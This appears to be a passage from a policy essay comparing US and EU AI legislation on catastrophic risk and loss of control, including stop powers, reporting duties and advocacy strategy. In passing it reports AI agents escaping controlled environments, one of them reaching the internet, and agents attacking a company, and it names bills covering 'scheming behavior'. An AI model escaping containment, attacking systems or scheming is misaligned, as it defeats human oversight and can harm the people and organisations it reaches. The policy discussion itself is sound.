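| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Four systemic risks, including loss of control | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Temporary emergency orders | Before Congress |
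| Senate negotiators' draft | Biological and nuclear threats, by one negotiator's account | Blocking a release | No published text by mid-September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence | No deployment without taking part in federal evaluation | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | Immediate pause, then charters and a permanent ban | Before Congress |
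| White House Accord | "Super Intelligence", meaning AI in general | None | Signed, but voluntary |

In the United States, the bills that mention superintelligence would give officials the most power, and none has become law. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would ban deployment of an advanced system if its developer had not complied with a federal testing programme. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, according to the copy on congress.wiki. CongressDocket lists loss of control and "scheming behavior" among the bill's covered incidents. The bill had not reached the floor more than a year after its introduction, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

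The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has poor prospects too. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but overriding a Trump veto would take 290 and 67 if every member voted. Even some allies doubt the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary.

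But American bills that describe concrete harms have not created a power to stop a model either. The Senate draft had much stronger backing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names its negotiators as Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Cruz described their subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He had earlier cancelled a committee session on AI legislation, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The American frontier laws that have passed are weak on this point whatever language they use, probably because developers resist a power to stop their models more than they resist paperwork.

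The comparison also confuses the argument with the people making it. Sanders favours strong federal control of many industries, and would probably have proposed tough rules for AI even if he had never heard of superintelligence. The EU got its stop powers through a law on AI products that does not depend on claims about AGI. Sanders's drastic bill may make the FRONTIER Act look moderate, and Steinhauser's reaction fits that idea, but one statement cannot show that the bill moved any votes.

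A bill that names loss of control can draw support from people who don't already fear it. A section-by-section summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office describes a bill that includes both rules to protect children from chatbots and a federal programme to evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. Blackburn rejected the 2025 deal on state AI laws partly out of concern for children's safety. If the bill advances, the parents who support it will also be supporting tests for a danger that few of them have campaigned about.

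### Would the tools exist without talk of loss of control?

Much of what a government would need to handle very capable systems is also useful against present harms. Someone who cares only about hacking has good reason to want a report when 1,200 agents attack a company, and a power to halt the test that produced them. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments. That argument does not depend on a theory of superintelligence. On this view, an advocate can ask for testing, reporting and stop powers and justify them by citing pathogens and cyberattacks, without mentioning superintelligence.

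The argument works for the broad powers but fails on some of their details, such as which incidents must be reported. Someone worried about hacking wants reports of break-ins, while someone worried about loss of control also wants reports of an agent that escapes its test, reaches the internet and does nothing further. Roughly this happened on 26 May, and it was apparently not reportable under SB 53. People who think only about victims would see no reason to change that.

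California's SB 53 lists evading control as a route to catastrophe because someone chose to include it. The phrase was in the bill by July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and New York's legislators adopted it when they copied the text. By contrast, the American testing centre's 2025 instructions listed only weapons and hacking.

If every advocate had kept to fraud and pathogens, the clause would probably not exist. It is less certain that its absence would have mattered in July, when the clause gave California no clear right to a report. The escapes might also have led people to make the missing argument anyway, since Sanders and the ten House members both cited them. But the federal draft of June 2026 dealt with loss of control before any of the escapes became public, so that part of the draft came from people's warnings rather than from the news.

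Not every advocate has to talk about loss of control. A few specialists can get it into a bill by explaining it to committee staff, while others campaign on harms to children or bioweapons and win votes that help pass the bill. This works only if the specialists speak openly. If advocates stay silent because each expects someone else to explain the danger, it may go unexplained.
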